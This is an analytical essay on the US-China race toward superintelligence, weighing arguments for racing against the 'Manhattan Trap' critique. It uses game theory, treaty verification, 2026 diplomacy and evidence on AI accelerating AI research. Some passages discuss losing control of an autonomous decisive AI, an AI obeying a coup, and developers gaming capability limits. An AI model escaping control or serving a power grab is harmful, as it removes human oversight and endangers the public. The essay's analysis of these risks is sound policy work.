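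Having a motive to make an argument doesn't make the argument wrong. A company that sells vaccines may be right that a disease is dangerous, and Aschenbrenner may have invested in chips because he believed what he wrote. Companies with opposing interests also use the race story. Anthropic has used it to support tighter export controls on chips, while Nvidia, which sells them, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Critics of the race story have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which gave $30 million to OpenAI under its earlier name and has close links with Anthropic.

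A person's motives matter more when we have to take their word for a fact. In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". We can't check a claim about a secret Chinese program the way we can check Aschenbrenner's reasoning, so it needs evidence from someone with less to gain.

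The article's stronger objection is that the Chinese government shows little interest in building AGI. The "AI Plus" plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would require. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI only as something to explore. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Aschenbrenner also predicted that the Chinese government would "wake up" to AGI later, so its present lack of interest doesn't refute him. *Against Aschenbrenner* replies that stories like his make the dangerous world he describes more likely.

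If China isn't yet racing, supporters of a safety budget should want to slow down now, because the American lead would be safer than they feared and the United States could use more of it for alignment work without falling behind. Anyone who argues for hurrying therefore needs evidence that China is close behind and trying to catch up, as well as an argument that superintelligence would be decisive.

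## The view that a decisive AI is too dangerous to race for

Supporters of racing expect superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would be a mistake. They call their argument an internal critique because it starts from their opponents' assumptions, so they don't have to settle how soon superintelligence will arrive or how hard it would be to control. But the critique doesn't apply to someone who thinks AI is an ordinary technology.

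This view relies on two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would be decisive, which requires military power to grow too fast for rivals to keep up or intervene. The second is that states understand this and act rationally to protect their survival. A state that didn't understand this would have no reason to race.

If both assumptions hold, a racing country risks war before its system is finished, loss of control once the system works, and harm to its own democracy even if it keeps control. With an 80% chance of avoiding each, it would have only about a 51% chance of avoiding all three.

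### War before the system is finished

Nuclear powers avoid war with each other largely because each could retaliate. An American superintelligence that could disable China's missiles would remove this deterrent, and China's leaders could foresee that. Katzke and Futerman think China might attack American data centers and chip factories before it happened. It might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that the United States would not respond with all-out nuclear war. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

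They see three ways to race without a large risk of war, and doubt all of them. China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then there is no race to win. The United States might keep its project secret, but China could monitor energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Or China might not attack because it expects to win, but then the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety. Spying doesn't solve the problem either, because China either steals the research and shrinks the American lead, or fails and has more reason to attack.

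Nuclear states have tolerated similar threats. In 1983 President Reagan announced a missile defense program that he hoped would make nuclear weapons obsolete. The Soviet Union protested but did not attack, though it could hope to overwhelm the defense with more missiles. In the early 1960s American officials considered bombing China's nuclear program and decided against it, but a few Chinese bombs did not threaten America's survival. Leaders seem reluctant to start a war over a weapon that may never work, so the risk of war would probably be highest when a superintelligence was nearly finished and few people still doubted it would work.

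### Losing control of a decisive system

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a developer is to lose control of a superintelligence. They argue that the risk is greater if the system is decisive, for two reasons.

One reason not to race for a decisive AI is the amount of harm it could do. An AI that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which people must launch, a superintelligence would act autonomously, and much of its military value would come from that autonomy.

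On this view, the speed of AI progress also makes the race dangerous. A decisive system has to outmatch both rival armies and the best AI those rivals have. This is much more likely if AI is improving very fast, perhaps through recursive self-improvement. Developers would then have little time to replace control methods that had stopped working, and the race would push them to move researchers from control to capabilities.

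The point about speed resembles Alexander's argument about fast takeoffs and has the same gap, since fast progress is dangerous only if control methods fail to keep up. The point about harm is harder to reject because it follows from the meaning of a decisive advantage. Even someone who favors racing and believes that control is easy has to accept that losing control of such a system would be serious.

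### Power at home

Whoever commanded a decisive AI would have an advantage over their own country's army, courts and legislature as well as over foreign states. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, asks how Congress could oversee an agency that had such a system, or how courts could enforce a ruling against that agency. Katzke and Futerman argue that, just as we want soldiers to refuse illegal orders, we would want the AI to follow constitutional principles even when its operators told it not to. Working out those principles would take research and public debate, and a secret crash program leaves little time for either.

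Alignment in the usual sense does not remove this danger, because a system that does what its developers and users intend is aligned even if they intend a coup. Somebody also has to decide whose intentions count and which orders the system should refuse.

A superintelligence could make dictatorship easier in a way that atomic bombs did not, because it could replace many of the officials and soldiers whose cooperation a dictator needs. Nobody can police a country with atomic bombs, and the United States remained a democracy while it was the only country that had them. In 1946 Congress put the weapons program under a civilian commission. A government could reduce the risk from a superintelligence by requiring several institutions to approve the system's most important actions. It would have to do this before the system was finished, which is harder in a race.

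### When racing is still the rational choice

Katzke and Futerman concede that a rational state might build superintelligence despite the danger. In their example, the United States is about to finish one and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers that just as bad as losing control itself, whether China loses control of the system or uses it to dominate everyone else. The United States therefore builds, because building carries the smaller chance of the worst outcome.

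An agreement could reverse this choice by making China less likely to build. If the agreement lowered the 20% to 5%, holding back would be half as dangerous as building. Any figure below 10% would be enough, so the agreement wouldn't have to rule out cheating entirely.

The example favors racing in two ways. First, it leaves out war, which the paper treats as a serious danger. If building also carried more than about an 11% chance of a catastrophic war, the total risk would exceed 20%, and holding back would be better even without an agreement. Second, the example counts Chinese domination as equally bad as human extinction. If China, like the United States, would have a 10% chance of losing control, then building is better only when Chinese domination is at least about 44% as bad as extinction.

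When the physicist Arthur Compton discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman's argument doesn't require leaders to be this selfless, because war and loss of control threaten a leader's own country too.

### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as its rival does too. They give each country 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 2 and the other gets 0. Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did. This contradicts their text, so it appears to be a slip.

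The table below compares these payoffs with a prisoner's dilemma, in which the only change is that a country gets 12 for racing alone.

| One country's choice | Its payoff if the rival holds back | Its payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back (either game) | 10 | 0 |
| Race (trust dilemma) | 2 | 1 |
| Race (prisoner's dilemma) | 12 | 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11%. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 1 + 11*p*, which is always more than 10*p*. A country would race even if it trusted its rival completely, and only a penalty or reward that changed the payoffs could stop it.

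The two sides therefore disagree about whether winning the race to superintelligence is better than nobody building it. If the three dangers are as serious as Katzke and Futerman think, winning is worse, and the game is a trust dilemma.

The low threshold of 1/9 depends on the payoffs chosen, however. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a country would hold back only if it thought its rival more likely than not to do the same. The threshold also rises if being left behind is much worse than a mutual race. With −10 for the country left behind, and 2 again for racing alone, the threshold is about 58%. A government that fears its rival more than it fears the technology will therefore need a great deal of trust in that rival to hold back.

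### Leaders who want to win

The people who decide whether to race may not have the payoffs in the table. A president might value dominance more than the public does, or might be confident that engineers can control whatever they build. The company that wins could make a fortune, while everyone would share the harm from a catastrophe, so companies might keep racing even if both governments preferred restraint.

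One reply is that leaders would also have a great deal to lose. A nuclear war or an uncontrolled superintelligence could kill them, and a system that stayed under control could give their power to whoever commanded it. Governments can also restrain companies by law, though Katzke and Futerman themselves think political will is a bigger obstacle than the technical problems of monitoring.

This reply works only on leaders who believe in the danger. A leader who thinks control is easy will see a prisoner's dilemma, and better monitoring won't change that. Evidence about how well alignment methods work therefore matters to diplomacy as well as engineering.

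### Checking that a rival has stopped

An arms control treaty has to let each side verify that the other is complying without exposing either side's military secrets. Katzke and Futerman take this tradeoff from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think it is the main reason that arms control is rare. According to later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, treaties work best when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is not yet integrated into the economy and the armed forces.

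By this standard, a treaty covering all AI would probably fail. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty against superintelligence could succeed, because building superintelligence would require enormous data centers that satellites can see, and no economy depends on it yet. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could also provide evidence. They also suggest keeping the computers that train frontier models away from those that run military AI, so that inspectors could check the training computers without seeing the military ones.

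Imperfect checks can be enough if both sides badly want to avoid a race. Suppose the United States thinks there is only a 10% chance that China will keep an agreement, which is slightly too low to justify restraint under the paper's payoffs. The United States then sets up monitoring that would catch half of all secret projects and never give a false alarm. If the monitors find nothing, the estimate rises to about 18%, which is high enough to justify restraint. But if the payoff from racing alone were 9, the monitors would have to catch about 89% of secret projects. AI Frontiers also argues, without using numbers, that states can tolerate more uncertainty when a race would be worse.

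A superintelligence project may be harder to single out than the paper suggests. A data center that trains commercial models could also train a superintelligence, and better coding agents speed up AI research as well as ordinary software development. There may be no clear moment when a product becomes a forbidden project. A government could also hide a data center in a steelworks that already uses a lot of electricity. Inspectors could respond by tracking chips from the factory onward and limiting the size of training runs, so they wouldn't have to judge what a run was for.

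Better algorithms weaken limits on computing power, because they let a developer do more with the same chips. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge this in a footnote, and the evidence for it has since grown. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Satellites can't detect a new algorithm, so the limits would have to become stricter over time.

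Inspectors inside a laboratory could see more, but they would face the same tradeoff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let the evaluator study how much AI was speeding up its research, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative to keep it from helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. If a company is this guarded with an American nonprofit it invited in, it is unlikely to show more to inspectors from China. But METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and a treaty might need little more than a conclusion from inspectors both sides trust.

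Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. If outsiders could check these figures, they could reveal an acceleration that satellite images would not show.

Inspectors also have to find a violation before it becomes decisive. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so other governments would have time to react. If a secret project could reach superintelligence in six months and inspectors usually needed nine months to find one, even a monitoring system that caught every project would usually be too late. An agreement made while everyone is still far from superintelligence would allow more time.

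Katzke and Futerman see little need for enforcement, because a country that cheated would restart a race it wanted to avoid. They contrast this view with that of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. The history of biological weapons shows the risk of relying on shared fear. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972 and then ran a vast secret program for almost two decades. Some Soviet officials believed that the Americans were cheating too, and the treaty had no inspections that might have corrected that belief.

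### Moves toward restraint in 2026

In 2025, AI Frontiers recommended that the United States and China begin with a dialogue between officials and technical experts, and then develop ways to verify restraint. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI guardrails earlier in 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). At their Washington summit in September, they agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms both points from the Chinese side. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

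Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. In an interview the next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not start major military action by itself. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how this would work. Bessent also said in the interview that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had that week further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

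None of these agreements limits the development of AI. The incident channel could still reduce the risk of war, for example if an AI agent broke into a foreign network and its home government needed to explain that it had not ordered an attack. The chip restrictions affect the 20% in Katzke and Futerman's example because they make it harder for China to build superintelligence, whether or not China consents to them. They may also convince Chinese leaders that the United States intends to win, which would make an agreement harder to reach.

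AI companies have gone further than governments in proposing limits. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to prove their safeguards work before each increase in AI ability. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports their concern that people might be unable to control an AI "vastly beyond our understanding", even if its developers had aligned it perfectly. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Although OpenAI is in the race itself, its leaders' argument implies that solving alignment would not be enough to keep people in control.

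OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested basing such limits on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its developers train it to be a useful assistant. A lower loss usually means a more capable model. Each laboratory would promise not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. But he warned that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. A laboratory could then obey the limit while its models kept improving.

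Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's proposed principles for AI legislation include a speed limit for this purpose, along with testing, auditing and evaluators with the same access as employees. A law would bind every American developer, including those that ignored a voluntary agreement, but not Chinese ones.

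The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has the same limitation. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a November article in the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

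In Katzke and Futerman's example, an American ban would be a mistake if the chance of China building a decisive AI stayed at 20%. The ban would make sense if China was racing mainly because it feared the United States, since that chance might then fall below 10%. A ban that took effect only once China adopted a similar one would avoid the risk of the United States stopping while China continued, but each country would still have to check that the other was obeying.

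### What restraint depends on

Katzke and Futerman's critique assumes that superintelligence would be decisive. If it wouldn't be, the main reason to race disappears, but so does much of China's reason to attack or to accept intrusive inspections. The United States and China would probably go on competing as they do over other technologies.

If superintelligence would be decisive, restraint is better for both countries only if their leaders consider winning alone worse than nobody winning. Each side must also believe the other agrees, and must be able to detect a secret project in time to respond. These conditions may become harder to meet as algorithms improve. If building superintelligence eventually takes only a modest data center, an agreement between two governments won't be enough, because many other countries and companies could do it.

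Progress on alignment could tempt the United States to race. In the example, suppose better alignment methods cut the American risk of losing control from 10% to 2%. An agreement would then be worth accepting only if it brought China's chance of building below 2%. But if nobody makes progress on alignment during a pause, the risk of losing control will be just as high when the pause ends.

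## Whether a small lead could become a decisive one

Aschenbrenner's case for racing and Katzke and Futerman's case against it both assume that superintelligence would be decisive. For a lead of a few months to become decisive, three conditions must all hold. AI must improve fast enough for a few months to make a large difference in capability. Rivals must not copy or steal the leader's advances in that time. And the leader must be able to use its better AI to overcome its rivals' existing weapons, especially nuclear weapons, which could otherwise still destroy its cities.

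### What a few months are worth

If capability doubles every *d* months, a developer that is *L* months ahead has 2^(*L*/*d*) times the capability of its rival.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 8 |
| 9 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 23 |

A six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, but 8 times as capable if it doubles every two months. If growth speeds up, the leader can therefore pull far ahead in capability while its lead in time stays the same. Fast growth also makes catching up more valuable. When capability doubles every two months, a rival that cuts its lag from six months to three reduces the leader's advantage from 8 times to 2.8 times.

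These figures are ratios of whatever quantity doubled, and capability has no natural unit. Gregory Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability* that no measure of AI has points that always stand for the same amount of improvement, whereas one more degree Celsius is always the same amount hotter.

It is hard to infer military advantage from a lead in AI capability. METR measures capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to Kinniment and colleagues, the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, and the best public models reach about 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Raschka found that the best Chinese open-weight model lags by 93 days. At that doubling rate, the leader's time horizon would be 1.8 times as long as its rival's, or 27 hours compared with 15. A software company might pay a lot for the better model,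 but an army using it would not necessarily be 1.8 times as strong.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Capability is most likely to start doubling every two months if AI speeds up its own development. The most detailed evidence on this comes from METR's study of Anthropic, whose method is described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

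METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that the acceleration was not caused by faster growth in the computing power used to train models. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

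Few forecasters expected AI progress to double in speed so soon. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that progress would triple in speed by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. The doubling is a smaller speedup than the one they were forecasting, but it came three years before 2029.

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for this, so other explanations remain open. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause. The likely cause was large-scale reinforcement learning, which taught models to reason before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit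 from this training a year later.

A new training method would explain the public scores about as well as METR's explanation, which is that AI sped up progress. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025. The cause matters for a lead because a new training method speeds up progress only once, and rivals can adopt it. If AI is the cause, each improvement could bring the next one sooner.

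OpenAI's data on pretraining loss raise a similar problem. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed 13 models that OpenAI had tested on internal code it had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast. Loss is the logarithm of a measure called perplexity, so if these are natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling 2% a year to falling 14%. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

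In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw thinks most of this jump reflects a backlog. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. The loss figures cover less than a year since the break, which is too short to tell a backlog from a lasting change.

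Two broader capability indexes stayed on trend when the loss broke from its trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text before they answer. A model could be much better at predicting the next word but only somewhat better at solving a long problem.

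In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google credited the new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview covered by The News International on November 29 that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Either a lot changed in a few weeks, or he was using a looser standard than the report.

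The evidence of faster progress is strongest for work that a computer can check. Epoch AI, a research group, found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The time horizon is also biased toward this kind of work. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, records how long successful attempts take, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, and the professionals know no more about the project than a new hire would. METR has found that agents do worse on messier work.

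Inventing a training method is messier. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. That technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement that the published technique did. This was an early test of one technique, but it is consistent with METR's finding that AI helps researchers a great deal without replacing them.

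### Computing power as a bottleneck

Even AI systems that never tire need chips to test their research ideas. If chips are the bottleneck, a million such systems will mostly wait for the same chips, and capability won't double every two months. Cotra (2026) uses a simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers if this bottleneck exists and progress has still doubled.

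In her model, capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. She assumes that labor and computing power matter equally in research, so the speed of research is proportional to the square root of their product. Making research two to three times as fast with the same chips therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labor, which she raises to perhaps 10 times because the easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

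The result depends heavily on how much extra labor speeds up research. If research speed depended on the cube root of labor, tripling it would take 27 times as much labor. If every idea needed a fixed amount of computing time, extra labor wouldn't help at all. Work that AI can't yet do limits the speedup in a similar way. A LessWrong discussion of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa gives the example of people who spend half their time on something other than coding. If they can't skip that work, even instant coding can only double their output.

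But developers have recently gained more from algorithms than from computing power. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each. That limit is about five times what outsiders think GPT-4 needed in 2022. He still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both can be true because a developer can use a lot of computing power on thousands of experiments to find a good method, then need relatively little to train the final model with it.

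*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a country whose algorithms are six months behind would need about 2.4 times as much computing power to train an equally good model. By Kahl's figures, American firms have about seven times as much computing power as Chinese firms, which is equivalent to about 13 months of algorithmic progress. Even if Chinese developers learned every American algorithm as soon as it was discovered, they would still have far fewer chips for using and improving those algorithms.

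### Copying, theft and the gap with China

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models range from three months to most of a year. Raschka counted 93 days. At the beginning of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. Ahmed warned that the gap could reach nine months. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the leader's time horizon would be 1.8 times the follower's with a 93-day lead and 5.7 times with a nine-month lead.

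American and British government tests of Kimi K3 showed a wider gap in hacking. Hacking may matter more in a war than general ability, so a general index could understate the American military lead.

These figures also compare public models, but the decisive ones may be private. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Chinese laboratories may have private models too, so it is unclear whether the comparison overstates or understates the gap.

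Keeping a model private also makes it harder to copy. Rivals learn from a public model that an approach works, and they can train their own models on its answers. A developer that used its best model only for its own research would deny rivals both advantages. It would lose sales, but in a takeoff it might consider the research more valuable. The four months that DeepSeek needed to match OpenAI's first reasoning model may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly a rival could copy a system it had never seen.

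Theft would still be possible. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers slow down substantially. If American companies build it that soon, they think China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief with the weights can run the model immediately, while one with only the recipe needs time and chips to train a copy first, but can then improve the method.

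How often the thief succeeds matters as much as what it steals. A country that steals the leader's newest weights every month is never much more than a month behind. If capability doubles every two months, the leader is then never much more than 1.4 times as capable, however long its original lead was. If the thief succeeds only once and can't improve the model, the leader is eight times as capable six months later.

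Chip exports affect how much a country can do with a stolen AI model. A country with a seventh of the computing power can run about a seventh as many copies of a stolen model that does AI research, and each copy will have fewer chips for experiments. American policy on chip exports has changed repeatedly. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules on chips again. But export controls could weaken the American lead in the long run by giving Chinese companies more reason to make their own chips and to find algorithms that need fewer of them.

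### Getting past nuclear weapons

A large advantage in AI might still not be enough to defeat a nuclear power. Suppose a country strikes first, and its rival fires back with 100 surviving missiles. A defense that stops 90% of them lets ten through. If better AI cut the defense's failure rate to an eighth of that, there would still be a 72% chance of at least one missile getting through. To reduce that chance to 1%, the defense would have to fail only once in 10,000 attempts, a thousand times less often than at first.

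A thousandfold improvement is about ten doublings. If each doubling of AI capability halved the number of failures, and capability doubled every two months, a country would need a lead of about 20 months. Nobody knows whether failures would fall that way. They might fall faster if AI found a new kind of defense, or stop falling if the rival built cheap decoys.

The leader would also have to build the defense while it was still ahead. The United States began deploying its current interceptors against long-range missiles in 2004 and has 44 of them. In tests, these interceptors have hit their targets little more than half the time. AI could design a better interceptor quickly, but factories would have to produce it and crews would have to test it. Even then, the government would be relying on a system that had never faced a real attack.

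Other methods need less construction. The leader might use AI to find submarines in data from existing sensors, or to break into the networks that carry launch orders. A cyberattack could be ready within days of a discovery, so a short lead is more likely to be decisive here than in missile defense. But nuclear states have spent decades preparing for the loss of their communications. British submarines, for example, carry a handwritten letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government is destroyed.

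### Gradual routes to dominance

Katzke and Futerman think a country is unlikely to gain a decisive advantage gradually, because rivals would have time to keep up or intervene. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, argued the opposite in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He drew an analogy with the industrial revolution, when a country a few decades ahead of its neighbors would have had a good chance of conquering them. If AI made technological progress ten times as fast, a lead of a few years would give a country the same advantage.

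This assumes that AI speeds up invention more than it speeds up imitation. If AI also helped followers to reverse-engineer products, train engineers and rebuild factories ten times as fast, a country that would once have been 30 years behind might be only three years behind, and the balance of power would be unchanged. Followers would find it harder to catch up if the leader kept its technology secret, unless they could steal it.

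In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought describes how a country could gain a decisive lead without conquest. Countries that all grow at the same rate keep their shares of world output. But if AI and robots do most of the work, a larger economy can build more of them and so may grow faster. A country with a moderate lead could then come to produce nearly all of the world's output.

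While economies double every year, a leader three months ahead produces only about 19% more than its rival. It produces twice as much once they double every three months, and eight times as much once they double every month. The leader wouldn't have to attack anyone or stop its rival from growing to gain this advantage.

Outgrowing its rivals might not give the leader a decisive advantage. The American economy was more than twice the size of the Soviet one for most of the Cold War, yet the Soviet Union could still have destroyed the United States. A much richer leader could eventually afford defenses that were once too expensive. But a rival whose share of world output was shrinking would have strong reasons to threaten the leader, steal its technology or demand a share of the gains, and its threats could be credible if it had nuclear weapons. The leader's growth might also slow, because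 mines, power plants and robot factories take time to build and the best sites run out.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is stronger for nuclear powers than for other countries. A state without nuclear weapons has far fewer ways to resist a country whose economy is eight times larger. A gradual takeoff could therefore leave China or Russia secure while most of the world came to depend on whoever led in AI.

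### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Some capabilities arrive in a single step even when AI improves gradually. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* named no algorithms and did not disclose their methods. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. According to The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

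One mathematical idea can break a secure cipher. A country that had the idea could read messages that a slightly less capable rival could not read at all. That advantage is closer to the atomic bomb than to stealth aircraft, though the announced weaknesses may be much less serious. The Financial Times reported that they do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

The discovery also suggests that this kind of lead may be short. If two companies can find such weaknesses separately, other developers may find them too once their models are good enough. Anthropic and OpenAI are both American and use similar chips and methods, so their near-tie is weaker evidence about Chinese developers. But a Chinese laboratory 93 days behind them would reach the same point in early March 2027. The two companies plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of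 that year, and many organizations will take longer. The Chinese laboratory might need more than 93 days, because the American models were unreleased and probably ahead of the public ones in Raschka's count, or fewer, because it now knows that such weaknesses exist.

The companies gave up most of the potential advantage of secrecy by making the announcement. Britain's success against Enigma in the Second World War lasted because the Germans did not know about it. A government that found a similar weakness might keep it secret and read its rival's messages for years. It could also decrypt old messages it had stored, which no later change in encryption standards could protect.

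Even this would probably not be decisive without other advantages. Reading a rival's messages can reveal where its submarines are going or what its leaders fear, which could win a battle or a negotiation. But it does not destroy missiles, and a suspicious rival could switch to couriers or to one-time pads, a form of encryption that no mathematical discovery can break if used correctly. For a decisive lead, a country would need advances in codebreaking, submarine detection and missile defense before its rivals had adapted to any of them.

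### What would settle the question

The next year should help to distinguish the explanations for faster AI progress. If AI is causing the acceleration at Anthropic, METR's figure of about 1.9 should rise as the models improve. If the acceleration came from a new way of training, as nostalgebraist suspects, progress should stay at roughly the new speed. If gw is right about the backlog, OpenAI's pretraining loss should return to roughly its old rate of decline. Lifland and colleagues' prediction will have been too confident if, at the end of 2027, a company would still rather keep its human researchers than rely on AI alone.

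Two further results would be strong evidence that research is becoming automated. One is agents inventing training methods as good as those in new papers; so far they have achieved only 15% of the gain from such methods. The other is progress that keeps accelerating at a laboratory whose chip supply is growing no faster than before, which would show that computing power is a weaker bottleneck than many people think.

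To find out whether rivals can keep up, we should measure the gap with China in doublings as well as days. If the gap stayed at 93 days while the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to two, the American advantage would grow from 1.8 times to 2.9 times. Evidence of a successful theft, or of a Chinese laboratory matching an unreleased American model, would suggest that rivals can keep up.

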